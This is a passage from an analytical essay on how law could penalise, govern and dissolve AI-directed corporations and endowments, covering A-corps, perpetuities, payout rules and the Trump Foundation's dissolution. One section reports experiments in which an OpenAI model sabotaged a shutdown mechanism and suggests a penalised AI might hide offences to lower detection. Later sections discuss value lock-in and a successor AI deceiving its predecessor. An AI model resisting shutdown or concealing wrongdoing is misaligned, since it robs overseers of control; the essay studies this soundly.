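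Besides deterring crime, prison serves to stop the offender from repeating it, which is called incapacitation. In an article quoted in the blog post *Soulless* (2018), William Robert Thomas disputes the common view that incapacitation has no place in corporate criminal law. In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, Braithwaite and Geis likewise argue that incapacitation and rehabilitation, which had lost favour for controlling ordinary crime, could succeed against corporations.

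AI control makes these ideas more practical in one respect, because an AI may be easier to change than the habits of ten thousand employees. A court might order a foundation to retrain its AI, restrict the AI's access to money or replace it. Such an order does not depend on how much the foundation owns, so it avoids the deterrence trap. The court would need someone with the access and skill to carry out the order, and a way to check the result. Replacing the AI would achieve little if the founding documents required the new one to follow the same harmful instructions.

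### What a long life puts at stake

A corporation can lose more than the assets it holds today. If a conviction leads to dissolution, it also loses whatever it would have earned or achieved later. The condition for a profitable offence becomes

**G > p × (A + V)**

where V is the present value of the future operations that dissolution would end, over and above the assets themselves. The fine drops out of the formula because dissolution here is assumed to take everything.

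Suppose the $5 million company earns a surplus of $3 million a year from its software and its decision-maker discounts future money at 5 per cent a year. A perpetual surplus is then worth $60 million today, while the next ten years of it are worth about $23 million.

| What the decision-maker takes into account | Value of future operations | Expected loss from the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Present assets only | Nothing | 0.2 × $5m = $1m |
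| The next ten years | $23m | 0.2 × $28m = $5.6m |
| All future years | $60m | 0.2 × $65m = $13m |
| All future years, but a successor keeps 80 per cent of the value | $12m | 0.2 × $17m = $3.4m |

The expected loss exceeds the $10 million gain only in the third row. Perpetual life can therefore make a penalty stronger. Coffee noted that managers have shorter time horizons than their firms, since every manager eventually dies and a firm need not. An AI that never retires could in principle weigh the whole future of the body it runs, a much longer view than that of a medieval abbot who surrendered his house for a pension.

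The effect is weaker for an endowment than it appears in the table. Most of an endowment's future income is the return on its fund, so a court that takes the fund has already taken that income, and counting it again would exaggerate the loss. Dissolution takes away only extras such as future gifts, a good reputation and a favourable tax status. And an AI would be patient only if its training and instructions gave weight to the distant future.

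As the last row shows, the offence becomes profitable again if another body takes over most of the work after the dissolution. For dissolution to deter, a state must prevent the business from reappearing under another name. It can require this much more easily than it can enforce it.

### Giving an AI something to lose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest case that penalties can work on AI systems directly. It begins with a householder who asks an AI to speed up an internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other firms. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them chose the connection.

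Arbel and colleagues want people to remain liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But the person behind an AI may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful owner cannot supervise every decision without losing the benefit of using an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare the AI to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It might be right to make Walmart pay, but it would be perverse if the law could do nothing to the employee, who could have prevented the deaths most easily.

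Their central claim, the "resource constraint thesis", is that a capable AI pursuing any long-term goal will tend to avoid conduct that puts its resources at risk, because losing them would make the goal harder to reach. A system that runs a vending machine needs stock, one that looks for new drugs needs laboratory time, and both need computing power. The AI only has to recognise that without money or computing power it will fail at its task, which does not require it to be conscious or to fear punishment.

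The penalty must also fall on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and hand over her own property before a court can seize it. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With thousands of AI copies, outsiders may not know which case applies.

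One proposal is a new entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. A public register would list the owners. The AI in charge would hold a secure digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything signed with the key or under one of these permissions would be the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not plead that a subordinate AI had gone beyond its role, because the law would not recognise that AI as a separate entity to blame. This would neatly solve half of the attribution problem, because a court could identify the responsible body by checking a signature. An offence that required intent would still need a further rule.

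The AI that holds the key would then have a reason to organise the A-corp carefully, because a system with different aims and broad authority could waste the assets or expose them to a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues expect it to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. Some A-corps would make mistakes, run out of money and disappear. Over time the survivors would be those that behaved like a single agent with stable goals, the kind of agent a penalty can influence. As the most severe penalty, the law could dissolve an A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues describe as "genuine shutdown" even if copies of its software still exist.

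They do not think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would prefer not to know who is behind an AI. So they would eventually require AIs to act through A-corps when doing anything significant in public, and require businesses to check their credentials. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they criticise Argentina's government bill for making an automated company liable for its agents without creating a register of keys and owners, since a victim may then be unable to discover whose agent did the damage. The criticism is fair for software that can't be traced to an owner, but not for a foundation that signs its contracts in its own name.

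### Where the argument is weakest

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that AIs respond to incentives. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models that they would never run again increased resistance among those that already resisted. These results suggest that a threat can change what a model does, but also that the model may try to defeat the threat. In the formula above, an AI can protect its assets by giving up the offence or by reducing p, the chance that anyone finds out, and a severe penalty makes both more valuable.

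The resource constraint thesis also assumes that the AI will still need its resources after the offence. If a foundation existed only to stop a particular dam, and its AI could do that with one bribe, the AI would have no further use for the remaining money, and the threat of losing it would do little to deter the bribe. Penalties should work better on bodies whose purposes never end, such as feeding the hungry or maintaining an archive, and most endowments are of this kind.

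Assets must also be large enough for the threat of losing them to deter. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the human owners, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still hold owners liable if they gave the wrongful orders or left the A-corp with too little capital. Otherwise, an A-corp with $5 million is in the same deterrence trap as any other company with $5 million. It is hard to see how the threat of losing such a modest fund could deter an offence that would cost society billions. The article mentions catastrophic one-off harms as a challenge, but its replies to objections concentrate on other matters.

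A-corps answer the worry that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop. An A-corp would gather its wealth in a form that the state can see and confiscate, and an AI with good lawful prospects would gain less by going rogue. Other A-corps that benefited from trade would also have a reason to defend the legal order. These are plausible advantages over a world of anonymous agents. But the same wealth could pay for lawyers, lobbying and better concealment, so more wealth does not necessarily give the state more leverage.

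An endowment lacks two of the controls the A-corp depends on. The first is a human owner, who could withdraw the assets and wind the company up if its AI pursued the wrong goals. The second is competition, which takes customers from a badly organised trading company until it runs out of money. An endowment can live on its investments for centuries, even if it is badly organised. It would still face the threat of confiscation, but the market would do little to remove an endowment that responded poorly to that threat.

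Dissolving a corporate body might matter little to the AI that controls it. Arbel and colleagues distinguish a goal that an agent must achieve itself, such as climbing a mountain, from one that anybody may achieve for it. An AI that wanted fewer people to die of malaria would lose little if a court gave its fund to another malaria charity, but a great deal if the money went to victims or the state. Who receives the money could therefore affect deterrence more than the decision to dissolve.

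### Arresting software as if it were a ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then injures somebody, there may be no person to hold responsible.

Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself. Shipowners have often been foreign or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the vessel while it is in port. If the owner does not settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious or guilty. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing this approach for AI, so that a court could seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

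The comparison is convincing where money is concerned. It shows that the law can treat property as the defendant when no person can be found, much as Congress did with the assets of Adams Express. This is usually unnecessary for an AI-directed foundation, which already has a name and can appear in court. The procedure would be most useful against a foundation registered abroad that kept its servers or investments locally.

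Software is less suitable for seizure than a ship, because an AI may have copies elsewhere. A court could perhaps sell a trained model to pay a victim, but a model that anyone can download for free would raise no money. The arrest of a ship also works largely because its owner will pay to release it. An ownerless AI has nobody to pay for its release unless the system itself controls other funds. Seizing the bank account and the servers would probably achieve more than seizing the code.

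### Protection from attainder

Medieval lawyers thought a corporation incapable of attainder, but modern American corporations have claimed protection against it in court. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass a bill of attainder, which is a law that declares a particular person guilty and punishes them without a trial. These cases involve ordinary companies, but they would affect any attempt to deal with an AI-directed body by naming it in a statute.

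In 2000, a leak closed a nuclear plant at Indian Point, north of New York City. The state legislature blamed the electricity company that owned the plant and passed a law to stop it from charging customers for the replacement power. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the constitutional ban on bills of attainder (laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial) protects corporations, and that this law was an unlawful punishment. The court accepted that a measure that would punish a human being might not always punish a company.

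Two later challenges failed. After Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., assumed in 2018 that the constitutional ban on legislative punishment without trial protects corporations. But it found that the law was not a punishment, because Congress was protecting government computers from a foreign threat. In 2020 a federal trial court in Texas rejected a similar claim by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, against restrictions on federal purchases of its equipment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether corporations have this protection.

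An American legislature would therefore take a risk by confiscating one AI-directed foundation's endowment by statute for past misconduct, as Parliament did to individual traitors. A general rule that courts apply after a trial, or a restriction against a future danger, would be safer. Idaho's and Utah's refusal to recognise AI systems as persons would probably not change this, because the foundation would bring the claim in its own name.

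## Succession: endowments whose decision-maker never retires or dies

People have always run endowments, even those that nobody owned. When those people die, their successors decide for themselves what the founder's purpose means, and outsiders get a chance to object. An AI system that applied the founder's instructions indefinitely would remove much of this turnover. English and American law already limits how long the dead can control property, but the best-known limit exempts charities. The strongest restraint on a large charitable fund is an American tax provision that requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year.

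### What changes when the trustees do

Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate who died in 1902, endowed scholarships at Oxford for young men. By 1977 they were open to women. *How Long Should the Dead Rule?*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, doubts that Rhodes would have approved but says the change was overdue.

Trustees often have this kind of freedom. Milway and Galligan, cited in Mintz and Hagle's *Perpetuity or Bust*, examined the governing documents of the top fifty American private foundations in 2020. They found that boards had more room to depart from the founder's plans than they perhaps realised, and that many had amended those plans.

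New managers do not always loosen a founder's terms, so rigid terms can last for a century without an AI. The La Verne Noyes Fund, which paid for soldiers of the First World War and their descendants to attend college, dissolved in 1937 and divided its money among 46 schools. News From The States reports that the schools' endowments still follow the rules Noyes set in 1919.

A change of trustees can also help creditors. An incoming trustee has good reason to check the accounts before taking responsibility for them, and may find unpaid debts or old thefts. If an AI never handed over to a successor, there would be no incoming trustee to make that check.

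The founder's heirs may have a claim if the endowment stops doing what the founder required. The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), the official notes to an English statute, describes a painting given to trustees for a museum for as long as the museum displays it. If the museum takes it down, the painting goes back to the giver or the giver's estate. Under the Act this right lasts at most 125 years, but the limit does not apply if the founder names another charity to take the painting instead. An old AI-directed endowment would therefore face little risk from the founder's descendants, but another charity could still stand to take the property, as the fraternity at St Giles did in 1423.

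### A trustee trained to think like the founder

Steve Murphy, an American trusts lawyer, wants to let founders go on advising their trustees after death. His paper *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025) describes an AI trained on the founder's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. The trustee would be an LLC with a human manager, and its operating agreement could require the manager to follow the AI's directions. Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but a manager who must follow the AI's directions would offer little protection against them.

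Murphy gives the example of Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for higher motives than profit. The paper began losing money after his death, and the trustees and the courts had to guess what he would have wanted. A trained AI could have given them an answer, but it would have been a prediction about a situation Pulitzer never faced, and nobody could have checked it with him.

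Even an accurate imitation of the founder would not remove the difficulty. A perfect imitation of Rhodes as he was in 1902 might well have refused for ever to admit women to the Rhodes scholarships, while trustees who were less faithful to him produced a better result by admitting them. *The Fifth Inheritance*, an FFI Practitioner article about family businesses, describes death as a boundary, since the dead could leave assets and instructions but could not keep taking part in decisions. An AI that imitated a dead founder would remove that boundary.

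People objected to perpetual instructions long before AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans* (2009) quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint about making "a dead man's intentions for a single day, a rule for subsequent centuries". Higgins's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* quotes the Sears magnate Julius Rosenwald, who thought perpetual trusts wasteful and often harmful.

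A founder has some reason to prefer an AI to human trustees. Human trustees can drift towards causes they prefer or towards the comfort of their own staff, and they can give jobs to relatives, which an AI doesn't have. A founder could also instruct the AI to revise the purpose as circumstances change. That would avoid Mill's objection, but the founder would be trusting the AI's judgment much as earlier founders trusted a board's. The endowment loses most if the AI must follow fixed instructions and no human has authority to overrule it.

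In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) proposes limiting how long purpose trusts can last and how many resources founders can tie up in them. These trusts serve a purpose instead of a human beneficiary, and her examples include trusts for AI companions. She argues that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards protecting the founder's freedom, and that this shift concentrates power in trustees.

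### The rule against perpetuities

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century. It voids a future right to property unless the right is certain either to vest (become definitely someone's) or to fail within a set period. The traditional period ends 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. For example, a gift by will to the first of Ann's children to become a doctor is void if none of them is a doctor yet, because the first might qualify more than 21 years after Ann dies. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 replaced this period with a fixed 125 years for most new English trusts.

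The traditional period lets founders provide for people they know and for the next generation during childhood. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, explains that the rule limits arrangements that unforeseen events could make harmful. Only human lives count towards the period, so an AI trustee that ran for a thousand years would not extend it.

But charitable trusts are largely exempt from the rule, and it matters little to a foundation that owns its fund outright, because nobody is waiting for a future right to vest. It mainly affects founders whose purpose turns out not to be charitable. Sitkoff describes a Texan who wanted money to accumulate for 346 years, until it could provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. In 2004 a court held the gift void because its purpose was not charitable. A trust that existed only to keep an AI running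 might fail for the same reason.

The rule is in decline even for private fortunes. By 2005, twenty American states had abolished it for trusts, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states that had done so by 2003. A Cayman Islands court lifted the rule for a family trust in March 2026, apparently the first order under a new power, according to the podcast listing *Into Perpetuity*.

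These perpetual family trusts have revived the old problem of the lord who never collects a relief. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a wealthy couple in 2025 could put almost $28 million into such a trust without paying tax. The trust is permanently free of federal taxes on gifts and inheritance, however large it grows. This exemption applies whether the trustee is an AI or a bank.

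### Thellusson's will and the fear of compound interest

Peter Thellusson, a very rich merchant, died in 1797 and left most of his fortune of about £600,000 to nobody then living. The trustees were to save all the income until the last of his nine surviving male descendants died, then give the whole fund to his oldest living male descendant. His family sued. One well-known estimate put the eventual fortune at between £19 million and £38.4 million, and people feared that such funds could threaten the nation's independence or even the Crown's power.

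The House of Lords upheld the will in 1805 because the waiting period complied with the rule against perpetuities. Parliament had already restricted similar schemes with an Act in 1800, which let a founder save up income for only one of four periods, such as the founder's own life or the 21 years after the founder's death.

When Thellusson's trust ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million, having grown by less than 0.9 per cent a year. The two trusts of £1,000 each that Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 also grew less than expected, although they spent most of their money halfway through their two hundred years. At the end, the Boston fund had less than $5 million, and the Philadelphia fund had less than half of that.

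Sitkoff argues that such a trust can gain a disproportionate share of wealth only by outperforming all other investments, which is nearly impossible. Fees, court supervision and laws that favoured bonds made it even harder for Thellusson's trust. An AI trustee might charge less than lawyers and invest better than a cautious Victorian trustee, so the failure of Thellusson's trust is weaker evidence that AI-run funds would fail than it looks.

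The 2009 Act removed the English limits on accumulating income for most trusts, including family trusts, but kept one for charities. A charitable trust can accumulate income for only 21 years, unless the founder chooses to have accumulation end at their own death, or a court or the Charity Commission provides otherwise.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

The closest historical test of an endless endowment began in New York in 1936. Jonathan Holdeen, a lawyer and businessman, thought governments should fund themselves from investment income instead of taxes. To prove it could work, he made some 186 trust agreements over the following decades, according to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). The trusts were to last 500 or 1,000 years, after which all their assets would go to Pennsylvania. Overcoming Bias' *Let Us Give To Future* quotes an account that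 puts his total contribution at $2.8 million.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) sets out the terms of a trust that Holdeen made in 1945. The trust would pay the Unitarians, a liberal religious denomination, one five-hundredth of its income in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on until it was paying them all of its income. Holdeen chose Pennsylvania because he hoped its courts would be friendlier than New York's, and he appointed his own children as trustees.

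Mises Wire quotes a press account saying that the Unitarians accepted the arrangement while Holdeen was alive. He died in 1967, and in 1971 they sued for all the income. They argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money.

By then the law was against Holdeen. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) had ruled on a will that directed income to be saved for 400 years for a Masonic charity. The Masons themselves asked for the money to be paid out annually, and the state's attorney general supported them. The judges called the 400-year plan "charitably purposeless" and adopted a test of reasonableness, under which a charity may accumulate income only as far as its purposes and circumstances justify.

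Holdeen's plan failed the same test, because much of the income would have gone unspent for centuries. The courts held the saving provisions "unreasonable, contrary to public policy and void" from the day he made the trusts. Pennsylvania then claimed the income already saved, but lost because the judges followed Holdeen's written instruction that any income the trusts could not lawfully save should go to the Unitarians. The judges did not end the trusts, which could keep their capital and pay out their income.

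By this stage, Holdeen's children had given up the full plan and told the court that they wanted to keep a reduced version of the scheme, without accumulation over the whole of the prescribed terms. The court refused to hear their appeal, partly because they were no longer defending what their father had wanted. An AI trustee might have argued for all thousand years, but it would still have lost, since the judges thought the main point beyond dispute. Its loyalty would matter more in an endowment with no one like the Unitarians, who had a claim to current income and a reason to go to court.

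### What a million dollars becomes

Before 1969, neither federal nor state law required American foundations to spend a minimum amount. Congress then made private foundations distribute 6 per cent of their assets a year, and cut the figure to 5 per cent in 1976. The current statute, reprinted in Missouri Southern State University's *Code Sections*, applies the 5 per cent, roughly speaking, to the value of a foundation's investments. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* explains the penalties: a tax of 30 per cent on any shortfall, and a further 100 per cent if the foundation does not make it up within 90 days of being notified. During the 1969 debate, Senator Gore proposed closing every foundation after 25 years, but the Senate voted this down.

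Suppose a charity starts with $1 million and earns 3 per cent a year after inflation. If it saves everything, it has $1 million × 1.03²⁰⁰ after 200 years, or about $369 million. If it pays out 5 per cent of the fund at the end of each year, the fund ends each year at 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.9785 times its starting value. After 200 years only about $13,000 is left, though the charity has given away about $2.4 million.

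| Rule applied to the fund | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None; it saves the whole return | $19.2m | $369m |
| Rule against perpetuities, with the exemption for charities | $19.2m | $369m |
| English limit: it saves for 21 years, then spends all its income | $1.86m | $1.86m |
| *Holdeen*: it spends all its income from the start | $1m | $1m |
| US payout rule: it spends 5 per cent of the fund each year | $114,000 | $13,000 |

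The limits on saving stop the fund from growing, but only the payout rule shrinks it. The third and fourth rows assume that the whole return counts as income. In one of Holdeen's trusts, profits from selling investments did not count as income and went back into the fund, so a trust on those terms could keep growing even if it spent all its income.

Holdeen's own formula would have restrained growth more than his critics suggested. If $1 million earns 3 per cent a year and all the income is reinvested, it grows to about $2.6 trillion in 500 years. Under his rising scale of spending, it grows to about $1.65 billion. Over 1,000 years, however, a trust on the same pattern reaches about $2.8 trillion.

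Whether sums like these are dangerous depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. In 1961 the *New York Times* warned that a thousand-year trust for Hartwick College "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) quotes this warning and replies that interest rates may not exceed economic growth in the long run. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 52 times larger after 200 years, and the fund, at $369 million, would have about seven times its original share. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the fund's share would not change.

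The effect of the payout rule depends just as heavily on the rate of return. A fund that earns about 5.3 per cent after inflation can pay out 5 per cent for ever without shrinking, and one that earns 6 per cent roughly quadruples in 200 years. The studies Mintz and Hagle cite mostly treat 5 per cent as the most a foundation can spend while keeping pace with inflation. One of them used market returns from 1950 onwards and found that by 1968 a foundation spending 5 per cent was giving away more each year than one spending 6 per cent. The rule would therefore shrink only foundations that invest poorly. If AI directors are unusually good at investing, a fixed percentage will restrain them less than it restrains human boards.

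### Changing a purpose that has failed

All of these rules concern money and do not change the founder's purpose. Cy-près lets a court redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one fails. LexBlog's *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells*, about a 2024 Pennsylvania case, describes the traditional test, under which a court could try to approximate the founder's intent once a trust's purpose was no longer legal or practical.

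An endowment's purpose can become foolish long before it becomes impractical. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy of Marin County, a prosperous part of California, and Murphy recounts how its value then rose sharply. The trustees wanted to spend some of it in other counties, but in 1986 a court refused because the money could still do some good in Marin, even if it could do more elsewhere.

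Cy-près would be weaker still against an AI-directed endowment, because somebody has to bring the problem to court. Buck's trustees did so because they were unhappy with her terms. An AI instructed to carry out the purpose would have no such reason to go to court, so the attorney general or a charity that hopes to receive the money would have to do it.

### Replacing a director that cannot die

In practice, an AI director may not last as long as a human one, despite the assumption so far that it is immortal. Companies that sell access to AI models usually withdraw each model within a few years, once a better one is available. A human trustee appointed at forty could outlast several models.

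A founder could avoid depending on a supplier by giving the endowment its own copy of a model and its own computers. Someone would still have to replace the computers as they wore out, pay for electricity and fix security flaws. If this cost $10,000 a year, the total annual payout of the $1 million fund above, under the 5 per cent rule, would fall below that cost after about 75 years. By year 200 its investments would earn less than $400 a year. Computing may become much cheaper, but a shrinking fund could still become too small to pay for running the model that directs it.

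Replacing one AI model with another is a succession, and someone must authorise it. Delaware's draft would let the company's member decide, but a foundation's founding documents would have to assign the decision to a board, the supplier or the outgoing AI.

If a board chooses the AI's successor, humans regain the power to change the endowment's direction, as the electors of an abbot could change the direction of a monastery. If the supplier updates the model automatically, it has in effect appointed a new director, perhaps without knowing that the endowment exists. Letting the old AI choose its successor would come closest to perpetual control, but it relies on one system to judge another that may be much more capable.

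A state could treat a change in the AI model that controls an endowment as a definite occasion to inspect the endowment or collect a payment, as medieval lords did when a tenant died. Registries that record new directors have no reason to record new software unless a statute requires it. The change would also be easy to hide, since a supplier can replace a model without changing its name.

### How long endowments last

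Most endowed bodies with perpetual terms do not last. In All About Estates' *When Private Foundations Die*, Malcolm Burrows, a Canadian adviser to donors, counts 3,073 private foundations that closed in Canada between 2000 and 2025. Of these, 1,917 gave up their registration voluntarily, 1,090 lost it for not filing an annual return, and 55 lost it after an audit. From experience, Burrows attributes the voluntary closures to tired directors, no succession plan, short-term missions, plans to spend everything, or too little money.

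An AI would remove some of these causes, since it does not tire and can file a return every year. Burrows's figures since 2013 imply that a little over 2 per cent of foundations closed each year. If that rate continued, about one in a hundred would survive for 200 years. If AI directors prevented every closure for a missed return and changed nothing else, about one in twenty would. These estimates are rough because some of the foundations were never meant to last. Even very rich foundations may choose to close. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today* reports that the Gates Foundation plans to do so at the end of 2045.

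Over longer periods, conquest and confiscation matter more than missed paperwork. Philip Trammell, an economist who has studied when donors should save and when they should give, objected to counting every failed waqf, or Islamic endowment, as separate evidence against perpetual charity, because a single conquest could close many at once. In his illustration, a wave of confiscation comes on average once every 200 years, which gives a waqf a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The online essay *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* replies that most old foundations were meant to be eternal and hardly any ended on a planned date.

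Trammell is right that the failures were not independent, so historians should not count Henry VIII's closures as hundreds of separate events. But this is little comfort to a founder, because at Trammell's rate even an endowment that never made a mistake would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. An AI director would improve those odds only if it could prevent or evade confiscation.

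### Could an AI keep an institution's goals fixed?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most ambitious case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

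They argue that institutions change because leaders die, successors want different things, and written rules do not cover new situations, and that digital systems could overcome each problem. An institution could store an exact description of its values in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. When a new situation arose, it could consult an AI that understood those values in detail instead of guessing at the meaning of an old text. If the AIs doing the work began to drift, the institution could check them against earlier versions or reset them.

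The philosopher William MacAskill later developed the idea. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution and which has the power to do so. The institution would keep copies of the AGI in several locations and periodically reload the original to test whether the systems then in charge still held to their original goals. MacAskill is "not very confident" that such developments will occur but thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

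An endowment could partly solve the problem of choosing a new model by reloading its first AI to examine and choose each successor. The endowment would need hardware that could still run the first AI, and that AI's judgment might be poor once the world had changed enough. A much more capable successor might also deceive the first AI. The scheme depends on giving the first AI the right goals, since reloading it would preserve any error in them.

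An institution can keep a perfect record of its goal and still lack the power to pursue it. Competitors may grow faster, allies may leave, and an institution that refuses to adapt may keep its values while losing its influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that outside forces could stop such an institution. Their strongest claim about survival is therefore about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and have given the means to defend itself. An ordinary foundation depends on the state's courts to recognise that it owns its investments, and it cannot defend them against that state.

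## Dissolution: who can end a perpetual body and what happens to its property

The state whose courts protect a foundation's investments can also end the foundation. A statute that gives a body "perpetual" duration sets no end date but does not guarantee the body will last forever. Delaware's draft gives an AI company perpetual duration but also lists grounds on which a court could dissolve it. The Mormon church in Utah received a charter "with perpetual succession" in 1851, but Congress dissolved the corporation in 1887.

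In Blackstone's day, a corporation's debts vanished when it was dissolved. Modern law requires someone to wind up a corporate body, which means collecting what it owns, paying its creditors and distributing the rest. A company's remaining assets go to its members or shareholders, while a charitable foundation's must normally go to another charity.

### Five routes to dissolution

The details vary from state to state. For an American charitable foundation, the main routes are roughly these:

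| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | How long it takes | Who gets the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dissolution | The directors | A lawful plan for the debts and assets | Usually months | Other charities |
| Administrative cancellation | The registrar | Unpaid fees or missing reports | Often years of default, then a notice | Nobody, until someone winds the body up |
| Attorney general's suit | The attorney general | Persistent illegality or abuse of powers | About 18 months for the Trump Foundation | Charities that a court approves |
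| Insider's petition to a court | Members or directors | Looting, waste or fraud by those in control | Months or years | Charities that a court approves |
| Legislation | The legislature | Nothing in court, within constitutional limits | Over six years for the Mormon church's money | Whoever the legislature chooses, within limits |

Voluntary dissolution is the simplest route, but it depends on whoever controls the foundation. An AI system with exclusive control and instructions to carry on for ever would have no reason to propose it.

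Administrative cancellation needs no proof of harm, so it is an easy way to clear out abandoned bodies, but it would rarely affect an AI that paid every fee and filed every report on time. Even a careless body may have years to correct its failures, since Delaware's draft would allow cancellation only after three years of unpaid tax. Cancelled American companies can often regain their status by paying what they owe. In Britain, the Crown takes whatever a struck-off company still owns, except property it held on trust, under a modern rule related to escheat.

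The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, usually supervises its charities. The New York Attorney General's *Trump Foundation Complaint* (2018) quotes statutes that let the attorney general seek dissolution if a charity has exceeded its legal authority, abused its powers contrary to public policy, or acted in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". A foundation that had done enormous harm once could argue that it had not acted persistently, and the state would then have to rely on another ground. While the case is pending, the court can forbid the foundation to use its powers or move its money. This temporary order might matter more than the final judgment if software controls the foundation, because software can empty an account in seconds.

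New York also allows a court to dissolve a charity if the directors in control have looted or wasted its assets, or have kept it going only for their own benefit. The attorney general has the same standing as a member or director to seek dissolution on this ground. The law is worded as if wrongdoers are human, so if an AI spent most of an endowment on its own servers, the state would probably have to argue that the human directors had wasted the money by letting it.

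A legislature does not have to prove anything in court to dissolve a corporate body, but the constitutional ban on bills of attainder limits what it can do to a named one. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the Supreme Court treated the college's charter as a contract that the state could not rewrite on its own. Most states have since reserved the power to amend or repeal the charters they grant.

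### Who can complain about a foundation

A company's owners lose money when its managers misbehave, and they can usually sue, replace the managers or vote to close it. A foundation has nobody in this position. Its donors have normally given up their rights over the money. A school that hopes for a grant has no right to receive one, so it usually cannot sue if the foundation spends the money badly. Human directors can complain about one another, but this is little help if they all follow the AI's instructions.

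The attorney general acts on behalf of the public. The Supreme Court explained why in its 1890 decision on the Mormon church, *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints*. It held that property given to charity becomes "in a measure public property", although the state must respect the donors' purposes. The Court also observed that the people a charity serves often cannot defend their own rights.

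This arrangement depends heavily on one public office, which may not notice a problem for years. According to the New York Attorney General, the Trump Foundation's board stopped meeting in 1999, but the investigation began only in June 2016, when its founder was running for president. An obscure foundation with tidy accounts could probably escape attention for longer.

### The Trump Foundation

Donald Trump set up the foundation in New York in 1987 and was its president until January 2017. It had no employees, and only Trump could sign for its bank accounts. Accounting staff at his company issued its cheques with his approval. If a payment request did not specify which of Trump's entities should pay, they used the foundation whenever the recipient was tax-exempt, without asking what the payment was for. An AI-directed foundation could look much the same on paper, with a board that does nothing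 and a single decision-maker controlling the money.

*Attorney General Underwood Announces Lawsuit Against Donald J. Trump Foundation* (New York Attorney General, 2018) summarises the state's lawsuit, which alleged that Trump had used charitable money for his own purposes. The examples included $100,000 to settle legal claims against his Mar-a-Lago resort, $158,000 to settle claims against one of his golf clubs, and $10,000 for a painting of himself. The largest sum was the $2.823 million that the foundation received from a televised Iowa fundraiser for veterans in January 2016. Trump's campaign staff decided which charities would get that money and when.

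The foundation tried to close voluntarily after the investigation had begun. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the state stopped it because the foundation wanted to close without oversight. Control over the closing mattered because a foundation that winds itself up can choose who gets its money and may dissolve before anyone has examined its accounts.

Barbara Underwood, New York's attorney general, sued the Trump Foundation on 14 June 2018. That December the two sides filed a plan to shut the charity and give away its remaining assets, as Sisak (2018) reported in *Trump Foundation agrees to dissolve amid lawsuit*. According to the judge's final decision, Scarpulla's *The People of the State of New York v. Donald Trump* (2019), the parties proposed eight charities, including the United Negro College Fund and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and the judge approved the list. The charities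 shared $1,782,910.92 equally.

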